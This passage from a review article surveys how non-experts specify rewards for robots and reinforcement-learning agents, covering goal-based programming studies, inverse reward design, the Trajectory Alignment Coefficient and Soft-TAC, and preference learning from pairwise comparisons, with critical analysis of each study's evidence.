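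These tasks leave out much of what makes reward design hard. Nothing happens by chance, and people can list every relevant fact. The researchers say the agents can't get stuck in loops, so the study hardly tests the mistake experts made in Hungry-Thirsty, where the agent keeps collecting a small reward forever. Participants also copied a behaviour from a video, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted the agent to do. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

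### Goals in place of numbers

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), users state goals and mark each one as high, medium or low priority, and the software turns these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues had users choose priorities instead of numbers because even experts struggle to assign suitable numbers.

Despite these labels, an agent may do better by staying in a nearby low-priority goal state than by going to a distant high-priority one, because the software uses a discount factor of 0.92. Staying in a low-priority state from now on gives a return of 12.5. Reaching a high-priority state after k steps and staying there gives 62.5 × 0.92ᵏ, which is lower once k is more than about 19. This would rarely matter in a simulated home with four rooms, but it could in a larger building.

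The study compared four ways of programming a simulated household robot by dragging blocks together on a screen. In step-by-step programs, people list actions in order and can add loops and conditions. Trigger-action programs consist of rules such as "if a person enters the room, leave". In the full specification, people list the goals along with every state and action the robot should consider. In the goals-only version, people list only the goals, and the software considers all the states and actions available to it.

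The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and analysed the work of 409 of them. About a third had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience of reinforcement learning. Each person completed a tutorial with a quiz and three practice tasks, then used one interface, chosen at random, for three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to someone whose location varies. A program counted as correct only if it worked every time the researchers ran it. If the task involved chance, they ran the program with five different random starts.

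| Interface | Correct programs | Average length in blocks | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 72.4% | 6.2 | 67.9 |
| Trigger-action rules | 67.9% | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goals only | 59.9% | 2.8 | 61.6 |
| Full specification | 50.7% | 8.7 | 54.5 |

The full specification did significantly worse than each of the others. Step-by-step programs were correct significantly more often than goals-only programs (p = 0.010), although the paper's abstract describes performance with goals only as similar to performance with both conventional methods. The difference between goals only and trigger-action rules was not statistically significant. Goals-only programs were much shorter than the rest, but people didn't finish them any faster. Participants who used goals only rated their confidence in their success at 4.05 out of 5 on average, though about 40% of their programs were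 wrong.

Stating goals helped most when a step-by-step plan would have been tedious. If a toy could be in any room, the person only has to say where it should end up, and the robot works out where to look. On tasks like this one, with many possible arrangements, people who wrote goals were right significantly more often than people who wrote trigger-action rules. On a simpler task with fewer arrangements, both conventional methods worked better than goals.

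The errors resemble those that Rani and colleagues found. Among people whose goals-only programs were wrong, 34% had listed a goal for every step of the task instead of just the outcome. Another 20% had written a goal that made sense to them but not from the robot's position. The robot senses only the room it is in and remembers nothing, so it can confirm that the kitchen is free of toys only while it is in the kitchen. It may therefore never be able to detect that it has achieved a natural goal such as "no toys in the kitchen, and the robot somewhere else". People also failed to put goals in a clear order of priority when a task needed one.

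About half of the people who made mistakes with the full specification left out a state or action that the robot needed. Listing these is a poor task for novices, because the robot can't do anything they forget to include. Errors with the conventional methods were mainly missing or faulty loops in step-by-step programs and contradictory rules in trigger-action programs.

### Why the two groups of novices did so differently

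People wrote correct goals 60% of the time in the study by Ayalew and colleagues and 18% of the time in the main study by Rani and colleagues. Both teams recruited online, and most participants in each study had little background in AI. No experiment has tested what explains the gap, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain it.

The most likely explanation for the different results is how people learned what the robot should do. Ayalew and colleagues told participants the desired result in words, such as moving the mail off the porch. Rani and colleagues showed participants a video of the whole behaviour, and they had to work out which parts of it were the goal. Watching a video encourages people to describe what happened in order, which is the mistake most of them made. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show which facts had become false, the share of correct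 goals rose from 18% to 73%, which fits this explanation.

Practice probably mattered as well. Participants in the block-programming study had a long tutorial and could run their program, watch the simulated robot, and fix what was wrong. Rani and colleagues showed participants a short demonstration, then collected their answers through a survey, and describe no way for them to see what their goal or reward would produce. But testing helps only if it includes the situations in which the reward goes wrong, and more than half of the experts in Hungry-Thirsty failed even though they could test their work.

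The results also look less contradictory when compared by format. In both studies, people tended to describe a task as a series of steps and did best with formats that accept steps (step-by-step programs in one study, reward tables in the other). In a reward table, points for a useful step can help an agent learn, but if the agent can repeat the step, the points can also lead it to keep doing so and never finish the task. The small worlds in *Goals vs. Rewards* largely prevented this, so the 47% success rate there is weak evidence of how well novices would do in a world like Hungry-Thirsty.

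### A separate reward for each environment

The experts' rewards often worked in some layouts and failed in others. One response is to let people write a separate reward for each environment they can see, rather than a single reward that works everywhere. Combining these rewards is then the difficult part. The method for this comes from inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

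Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, M the environment she wrote them for, and w a guess at the weights she really wants. Then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average return, judged by w, of an agent that follows w̃ in M. The number β expresses how careful the designer is. If β is large, she almost always picks one of the best rewards for M, and if it is zero, she picks at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each guess:

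P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

P(w) is how plausible the guess was beforehand. The software must also compare her reward with all the others she could have written, because otherwise a guess that gives every behaviour a high return would always score highest. This comparison is too large to compute exactly, so the researchers approximate it.

In the lava example, a guess that penalises lava heavily and a guess that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on the lava-free training maps. V is therefore the same for both, and the robot can't tell from her written reward which guess is right. If it plans for the worst plausible reward, it goes round the lava.

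Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with rewards that they generated themselves. It reduced the number of routes that crossed lava, though by less when the robot relied on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava. They note that the robot would also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. The experts' mistakes cast doubt on their assumption that designers err at random. If a designer's reward makes the agent sit at the water even in her training layout, the method treats this as evidence that she wants it to drink.

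Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extended the idea to several rewards by multiplying the evidence from each one:

P(w | all rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

The robot then plans with the average of the weights that this formula makes plausible. Averaging the weights people wrote would not work, because some of those numbers are meaningless. In a room that contains a vase but no person, for example, the slider for distance from people has no effect on what the robot does, so someone can leave it anywhere. That setting doesn't affect the formula's result, because the formula depends only on the behaviour that each reward produces in its own room.

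Ratner and colleagues ran two main studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Thirty people set sliders for types of terrain on five grid maps, and 60 set sliders for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each person designed a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them. The researchers showed participants the desired path each time and measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot loses in new environments by following the reward it was given.

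Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing single rewards and led to 69.8% less regret, and people found it easier. Applying the same kind of statistical inference to the single rewards improved them on the grid maps, but they still did significantly worse in both studies, so the inference alone doesn't explain the benefit. In the grid study, everyone wrote the separate rewards first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison, but the arm study varied the order and found the same thing.

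Three further grid experiments with 80 people each showed when the method helps. Across them, it reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%, both smaller reductions than before.

- Number of features: separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, each reward was as hard to write as the single one, and with only two, both methods were easy.
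- Number of maps: the time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower with separate rewards overall.
- Difficulty of each map: when few rewards produced the right path on a map, the improvement in regret was no longer significant.

Ratner and colleagues provide better evidence about reward quality than most interface studies do, because they tested the finished rewards in environments that participants had never seen. But unlike a householder, participants had a path on the screen to copy and sliders for the same features that the true reward used.

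### Dials for ready-made terms

The sliders in those studies spare people from inventing the parts of a reward. *MyoInteract*, the tool for simulating human movement, applies the same idea to a much more complex agent. Its simulated arm has 26 muscles, and its reward has four terms:

- the distance from the fingertip to the current target, plus the distances between the remaining targets
- a bonus for reaching each target
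- a bonus for completing the whole task
- a penalty for muscular effort.

Users set the weight of each term, and the screen immediately updates the full equation. Pop-up notes give the smallest and largest value each term can take, which helps because a term's effect on the reward depends on its size as well as its weight. During training, graphs show how much each term contributes, so a user can see, for instance, that the agent is earning its reward by saving effort rather than by reaching targets.

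Short training times make this kind of tuning more practical. Training on the standard pointing task took 6.9 hours with an earlier system and about 36 minutes with *MyoInteract* on the same hardware.

Twelve researchers in human-computer interaction tried the tool in a two-hour workshop. After a 20-minute lesson, they had 15 minutes to set up a task of their own and start training. They rated the ease of setting it up at 3.6 out of 5, and most said they were satisfied with the resulting behaviour. The workshop had no comparison group and no independent measure of whether the rewards were good. Each participant evaluated one trained agent and then described what they would change, such as weights that might reduce jerky movement, so the study doesn't show whether a second attempt would have been better.

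Ready-made terms don't guarantee a good reward. *MyoInteract* warns that poorly balanced weights can slow training or produce unintended behaviour. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* tested similar terms and found that agents rewarded only for closeness moved to the correct button but touched it from the side and failed to press it properly. In a pointing task, they hovered near the edge of the target and didn't stay inside for long enough. Adding an effort penalty changed little. The researchers left out rewards based on effort alone, since the best way to save effort is not to move. A user who raises one weight and lowers the others may not foresee these problems, and *MyoInteract* has no equivalent of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for checking draft weights before training.

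Someone also has to decide which terms to include in the reward. If a car's reward includes tolls, fuel and total trip cost, it counts tolls twice, and the weights no longer mean what they seem to. Shi and Knox propose drawing a diagram of which quantities cause which others. A quantity doesn't need its own term if the reward already accounts for everything that directly causes it, so tolls and fuel together would cover trip cost. An algorithm then finds the least burdensome set of terms that covers everything the person cares about. The process infers the weights from people's choices between hypothetical outcomes, so nobody has to set them by hand. Shi and Knox intend it for non-experts but haven't tested it with users, and it assumes that someone can draw the diagram correctly.

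## Scoring a draft reward against ranked examples

People can often tell good behaviour from bad in a task they know well, even if they couldn't write a reward function for it. With the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, they rank recorded clips while someone else proposes a reward. Software immediately scores how well the reward agrees with the ranking, from −1 to 1, without training an agent. Muslimani and colleagues tested the score in two user studies, one on choosing between rewards and one on tuning weights. In both studies, people who saw the score ended up with better rewards, but each study had only 11 participants, all of them practitioners.

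### Choosing between two written rewards

In the first study, Muslimani and colleagues taught participants the rules of Hungry-Thirsty and showed them videos of 12 trajectories, with a ranking presented as a domain expert's. Participants then saw two rewards at a time, each made up of four numbers, and picked the one that better reflected the ranking. They could always consult the videos and the ranking. They made some choices with no further help, some with each reward's score, and some with the score and a plot that compared the two rankings clip by clip. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric than those trained on the other.

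| | Rewards only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not.

Reading the formulas was an unreliable way to choose. Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than chance, and six people took longer than they did with it but still chose worse. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen. Three others chose correctly every time without the score.

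A simple rule would have given the right answer for all 12 pairs that the paper lists: pick the reward with the lower number for being hungry but not thirsty. A positive number there pays the agent for staying at the water, the mistake that caught many of the experts studied by Booth and colleagues. One of the pairs was:

| Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Hungry-free steps per episode |
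|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.7 | 0 | −3.1 | 5.1 | 33.5 |
| −3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The second reward looks more sensible because its numbers rise steadily as the agent's situation improves. That may be why people found such pairs hard.

Four pairs included a reward whose problem is harder to see. Its values, in the same order, are −0.05, 0.2, 1 and 1. By the simplified calculation in the previous section, it gives about 0.54 per step for the cycle of eating and fetching water and 0.175 for staying at the water. It therefore favours the right behaviour, yet agents trained on it averaged only 1.6 hunger-free steps out of 200. They probably settled for the small, steady reward at the water before they learned to eat. To reject this reward from its values alone, a person has to predict how an agent will learn as well as which behaviour the reward favours.

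In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward produced fewer than two hunger-free steps per episode, so the study mostly tested whether people could avoid rewards that fail almost completely. Both rewards worked to some extent in only one pair (39.1 steps against 30.8), so the results provide little evidence about whether the score helps people make finer choices.

The test also favoured the score because the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that decided which choices were correct. Participants could do well by picking the higher score without understanding either reward. The plot might have helped them understand the rewards, and 73% of participants liked the condition with the plot best, but it raised the success rate by only two percentage points.

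### Tuning eight weights

The second study used rankings from a real person and a harder task. Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners to set weights for eight reward features in the simulated moon lander. Four features measure changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact with the ground. The other four record side engine use, main engine use, crashes and safe landings.

The expert, one of the researchers, picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs, using only the videos. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and the expert's choices. They could then enter weights, look at the feedback and revise the weights as often as they liked.

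After each change, the five people in the control group saw the return of both clips in every pair, so they could check whether the clip the expert preferred had the higher return. The other six participants saw the same information plus the score. Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the control group. Average workload was also lower with the score (2.81 against 4.07 out of 7), although people still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 in the control group.

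The individual results, ordered by final score, show how uneven the outcomes were:

| Group | Final score | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| With score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Control | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
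| With score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The paper reports a p-value of 0.042 for the difference in landings, but it uses a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test on the same results gives about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a difference in workload is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.036. The groups are so small that if one more control participant had matched the successful one, the control group's average would have been 40% instead of 20%.

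The three lowest-scoring rewards all had at least one weight with the wrong sign. One control participant gave the agent 20 points for crashing. Two other participants, one in the control group and one who could see the score, rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. The distance feature measures how much the distance has grown, so its weight must be negative to reward an approach. The participant who could see the score stopped after 16 adjustments, at 0.42. A low score can alert people to a problem, but it doesn't show them which weight to fix, and working that out may be even harder for people without training.

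Above about 0.6, the score predicted landings poorly. One reward scored 0.62 and produced a perfect landing rate, while another scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad. The participant whose reward scored 0.73 had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward captures the main goal clearly but gives the agent no guidance until it lands safely, and the agent reached the pad only 17% of the time.

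It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from summarising the feedback in one number. The final scores include 0.73, 0.75 and 0.76. These are too close together to be based on only 15 pairs, because reversing one pair would then change the score by about 0.13. They were probably calculated from all 148 pairs. If the score on screen was too, participants who saw it had information about 133 pairs that the control group never saw.

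### How much the ranking matters

A score is only as useful as the ranking behind it, and a small set of comparisons may not be enough to make it reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to filter rewards that a language model had written for a racing game. The system generated ten rewards per round and trained agents on the five with the best scores. A model that can interpret video then compared the trained agents, and the system used those comparisons to score later rewards.

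Ma and colleagues tested whether the reward with the higher score also produced the preferred agent. The score predicted this clearly better than chance only when they computed it from about 100 preferences. Their system collected at most 40 (ten per round for up to four rounds), so they concluded that the filter had probably done little. Even this test may overstate the score's accuracy, because they computed the score from some of the preferences it then had to predict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise consider the coefficient a strong measure only when the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough.

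Ranking clips is more efficient than judging pairs separately. A person can rank 12 clips with about 30 well-chosen comparisons, and the ranking gives the order of all 66 pairs. But in one condition of the first study, the score saved only about five and a half minutes across a participant's choices, and making 30 comparisons at 11 seconds each would take just as long. The ranking is more worthwhile when people reuse it to check many drafts, as they did with the moon lander.

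People also disagree about what good behaviour looks like. Ma and colleagues asked ten people familiar with the racing game to compare agents, and the participants agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs, which is a coefficient of 0.57 if there are no ties. A reward that scores 0.57 against one person's choices therefore matches them about as well as another person would. Raising the score much further may mean fitting that one person's taste, which is useful for a household robot but less so for a system that many people share.

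Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score could mislead designers if the ranking does not reflect what the person believes. For example, someone might rank Hungry-Thirsty clips by how rarely the agent is thirsty and forget that it also needs to eat. A reward that keeps the agent at the water would then score well, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. Neither study tested this risk, because the researchers supplied the ranking. A non-expert working alone would need to notice errors in their own ranking.

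### Letting software find the weights

If people tune weights mainly to raise a score, software can do that part for them. The difficulty is that the coefficient stays the same until a change in the weights reverses a pair, and then it jumps. Most learning algorithms need a measure that changes smoothly, so that they can work out which small adjustment would help. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC:

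Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and α controls how sharply it does so. When α is very large, each correctly ordered pair contributes almost 1 and each wrongly ordered pair almost −1, so the average approaches the original coefficient if there are no ties. The software adjusts the weights to maximize this average.

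Cross-entropy loss, the usual alternative to Soft-TAC, is more strongly affected by answers that conflict with the rest. In a toy example in the paper, five items have feature values from 0 to 4, and the software must learn one weight, w. Four comparisons correctly favour the item with the higher value, but a fifth wrongly prefers 2 to 4. When w and α are both 1, cross-entropy makes the correct answers push w up with a total force of 1.08 and the wrong answer push it down with a force of 1.76, so w falls. With Soft-TAC, the forces are 1.68 up and 0.14 down, so w keeps rising.

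This helps when the unusual answer is a mistake. But if it comes from the only comparison that shows a rare danger, such as a robot carrying a knife towards someone, Soft-TAC may largely ignore it. The researchers proved that wrong answers don't change the best solution under certain conditions, including that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof also requires α to grow without limit, but their experiments set it to 1.

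The results varied by task. On the moon lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards using all 148 of the expert's comparisons landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Soft-TAC result was only slightly better than the 63% that practitioners achieved with the score after seeing just 15 of the comparisons.

The lander's original reward had a higher landing rate than all of these, at 100%, although its coefficient was only 0.62, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for the rewards learned with Soft-TAC. This may be because the expert's comparisons covered more than landing. For instance, when both clips showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one, because the quick crash used less fuel.

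For two further tests, the researchers converted people's ratings of clips of simulated robots into pairs. For a robot arm, Soft-TAC produced better agents than cross-entropy from six of seven people's ratings, but the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). For a hopping robot, Soft-TAC produced better agents from three of six people's ratings, with no clear difference overall.

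The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ordered clips by lap time and used them to learn how strongly to reward progress along the track. The average lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the original reward, and Soft-TAC's improvement over each of the other two was statistically significant. Yet the two learned rewards had almost identical coefficients, about 0.97. The test shows that the method can learn a measurable goal, but because lap times supplied all the preferences, it does not show whether the method can learn what a person wants.

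For driving style, experts ranked videos from aggressive to timid. Agents trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward averaged about 24 collisions per race, compared with one for the timid reward. The timid reward had a coefficient of about −0.27, so it disagreed with the experts on more pairs than it agreed on, even though the agent drove as intended. The researchers fixed every weight except those for overtaking and collisions, which the software could change. Soft-TAC can spare people the work of setting weights, but in these tests someone with technical knowledge still chose the features and decided which weights the software could change.

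## Inferring a reward from pairwise comparisons

Soft-TAC learns weights from comparisons that someone has already made. Other systems start with no comparisons and learn the reward by repeatedly asking a person to choose between two clips, so the person never has to see a weight or a formula. But each choice reveals little, and people find some pairs almost impossible to judge. In four small studies, participants generally taught better rewards with the same number of questions when software chose the pairs more carefully or brought up particular features. In the two most recent, the researchers told participants what to prefer.

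### From a choice to a reward

The procedure is a loop:

1. Software shows the person two clips of behaviour.
2. The person picks the better one.
3. The software adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit the choices so far.
4. An agent trains on the estimated reward, or a planner finds the best path under it.
5. The software picks another pair, often from the new behaviour, and asks again.

Step 3 needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Most of these systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

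P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward of clip A under the person's hidden reward function, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The probability that the person picks A depends only on the gap between the two clips' totals. If the totals are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is three points ahead, 95%. The model therefore predicts less consistent choices when the totals are close. It also assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, which they may not do.

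Suppose clip A shows a robot carrying coffee around a laptop, and clip B shows it taking a quicker path over the laptop. The software considers two rewards equally likely: a cautious one that scores A one point above B, and a hasty one that scores A one point below B. A person with the cautious reward picks A with probability 0.73, and a person with the hasty reward does so with probability 0.27. If the person picks A, Bayes' rule gives the cautious reward a probability of

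0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If the person then picks the careful clip in another pair with the same one-point gaps, the probability rises to

0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88

If they had picked the quick clip in that pair, the probability would have gone back to 0.5, so a single mistake has no lasting effect. With gaps of three points, one answer would have raised the probability to 0.95. The scale of the rewards therefore determines how much each answer changes the probability, and if the scale is too large, one careless answer can lead the software to infer the wrong reward.

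When a reward has only a few features, software can track the probabilities of many possible sets of weights in this way. A neural network has too many adjustable numbers for that, so researchers usually look for the one reward that best predicts the answers. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

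If the person picks A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If they call the clips equally good, both are 0.5. When the current reward implies a 73% chance that the person will pick A, the loss is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B.

Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether the reward includes a fixed amount at every step. That amount can matter in tasks that vary in length, as in the parked car example.

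### Backflips and Atari games

Researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons on simpler problems. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their reward network takes the agent's observations and actions as input, so nobody has to choose features. While the agent practises, a person compares clips of its behaviour and the reward network learns from those comparisons.

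The clips lasted one to two seconds. In the main tests, most of the answers came from contractors who were unfamiliar with the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The contractors were non-experts, but they expressed goals that the researchers had set.

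In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results were mixed in seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm.

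The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The backflips show that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write down, but they don't show that a non-expert can convey one this way, because the researchers made the comparisons themselves.

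Asking questions throughout training was important. In tests with simulated answers, some agents learned bizarre behaviour when the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, for example, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Clips from early training show a clumsy agent, so they give little information about what a skilled one might do.

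Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers too, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

This formula makes the cross-entropy loss less sensitive to mistakes by giving the person at least a 5% chance of picking the worse clip, however obvious the better one is.

Later methods are designed to need fewer comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward, such as one for moving a robot's hand closer to an object, and uses comparisons only to correct it. With 400 comparisons from five volunteers, agents learned to open a simulated window faster and more reliably than with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that has no such starting point. The volunteers could also see each clip's total reward, so they weren't relying on their own judgement alone.

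The same paper used simulated answers to test the effect of mistakes. When 10% of the answers were wrong, a standard method succeeded at pressing a button 16% of the time, compared with 99% for the method that started from a rough reward. With 15% wrong, the success rates were 2% and 46%. Mistakes can therefore greatly lower the success rate, and people probably make more of them when the questions are hard.

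Answers from untrained people can be almost as useful as simulated ones. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four people from outside robotics compared clips for four simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents scored 67.2 on average with their answers and 67.6 with simulated ones. The gap was wider (86.5 against 93.4) on three walking and hopping tasks, for which the human answers came from an earlier study.

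Comparisons have worked less well on some real robots. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robots on four tasks, including folding shorts and putting toast on a plate. Robots that learned from overall comparisons succeeded 33% or 34% of the time on average, depending on how much feedback they received, compared with 31% for robots that only imitated demonstrations. A method that learned several dimensions of the reward reached 75%, which suggests that a single overall judgment of each pair can leave out too much information.

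### Choosing which clips to show

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information. Ten answers can therefore identify one reward among at most 1,024 candidates, or fewer if some answers are unreliable. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) calls this an important limitation of comparisons and proposes that robots choose each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be.

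Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different random samples of the answers, then asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They described this method as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than asking about randomly chosen pairs.

Another method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Asking Easy Questions* that it doesn't account for how easily people can answer. Their example is a robot that reaches for plates and has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would split the possible speeds in half, and so would asking about 2 and 8. People can't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1, but most could choose between 2 and 8.

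Volume removal scores a question only by how evenly the software predicts the answers will split, so it can't favor the easier question. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question comparing two identical clips gets the highest possible score. They argue that the method works in practice only because the software's search usually stops at another question before it finds this useless one.

Their alternative, information gain, takes account of how sure the person would be:

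information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin toss. H(answer) is the uncertainty in the software's prediction of what the person will pick. H(answer | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights w were known, and it is high when the two clips seem about equally good to that person. The average is over all the weights that are still plausible.

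The table applies the formula to the cautious and hasty rewards from the coffee example, when the software considers them equally likely.

| Pair of clips | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The rewards differ by one point, in opposite directions | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
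| The rewards differ by five points, in opposite directions | 1 bit | 0.06 bits | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal scores all three pairs equally. Information gain scores the five-point pair highest. A cautious person and a hasty person would both find that pair easy to judge, but they would choose different clips.

Questions tend to get harder as the reward estimate improves, because the remaining candidate rewards differ less and less. Bıyık and colleagues therefore assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question is worth its penalty.

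Fifteen people tested the two methods on simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and 12 people tested them on a reaching task with a robot. Participants expressed their own preferences, but first ranked a list of features to help them stay consistent. Each answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions, although they judged only one pair of trajectories per task. The researchers skipped this comparison for the reaching task because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard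 way to choose questions in preference learning.

### Inventing scenes to ask about

A good rule for choosing questions helps little if the available clips are too similar. For example, if no route in a delivery robot's neighbourhood crosses asphalt, comparing routes can't show whether the user minds asphalt. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating both the behaviour and the scene. It draws a varied set of plausible reward weights from its current estimate, plans the best path under each, and finds the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It repeats this in many imagined versions of the scene, such as one with gravel in place of grass, and shows the person the most informative pair it finds.

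The researchers tested CRED with 25 people recruited on a university campus, who answered six questions per task based on preferences the researchers assigned. In a tabletop task, the robot was supposed to avoid passing over electronics, and in a navigation task it was supposed to avoid asphalt. The researchers measured success by the correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one, where 1 is a perfect match.

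One of the two comparison methods showed random paths in random scenes. The other used a fixed scene and showed paths that were best under the current average estimate, with some random variation. The table gives medians.

| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, navigation | Workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random paths in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
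| Paths from the current estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED's correlations were significantly higher than those of the other methods, except that the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 on the tabletop task was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues noticed a few outliers on that task and suggest that some participants may not have followed the instructions.

A participant could have followed the instructions and still had a correlation below 1, because the instructions didn't specify how much worse asphalt was than grass. The assigned navigation reward penalised asphalt two and a half times as heavily as grass, but participants were told only that the robot should avoid asphalt and that routes over grass might be less energy efficient.

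The random paths also show why tests with simulated users aren't enough. In simulated navigation, random paths in random scenes did about as well as CRED, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered more varied terrain. A simulated user can compare two aimless routes as easily as any others, but the real participants found such pairs harder to judge, and with them the method did worse than CRED.

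### Repairing rules that people drew

Comparisons can also improve a specification that someone has already written. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people drew traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of an industrial site. The rules could be roads, slow zones or areas to avoid, and each participant drew between 10 and 38 of them. Participants then chose between two routes up to 20 times, and one of the two was usually the best found so far. The screen listed each route's duration and the rules it broke.

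The software measures the importance of each rule in time. Suppose a route through an area the robot should avoid saves 30 seconds and breaks no other rule. If the person accepts the route, keeping the robot out of that area is worth at most 30 seconds to them. If they reject it, it is worth at least 30 seconds. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method treats every answer as certain, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the person's true weights.

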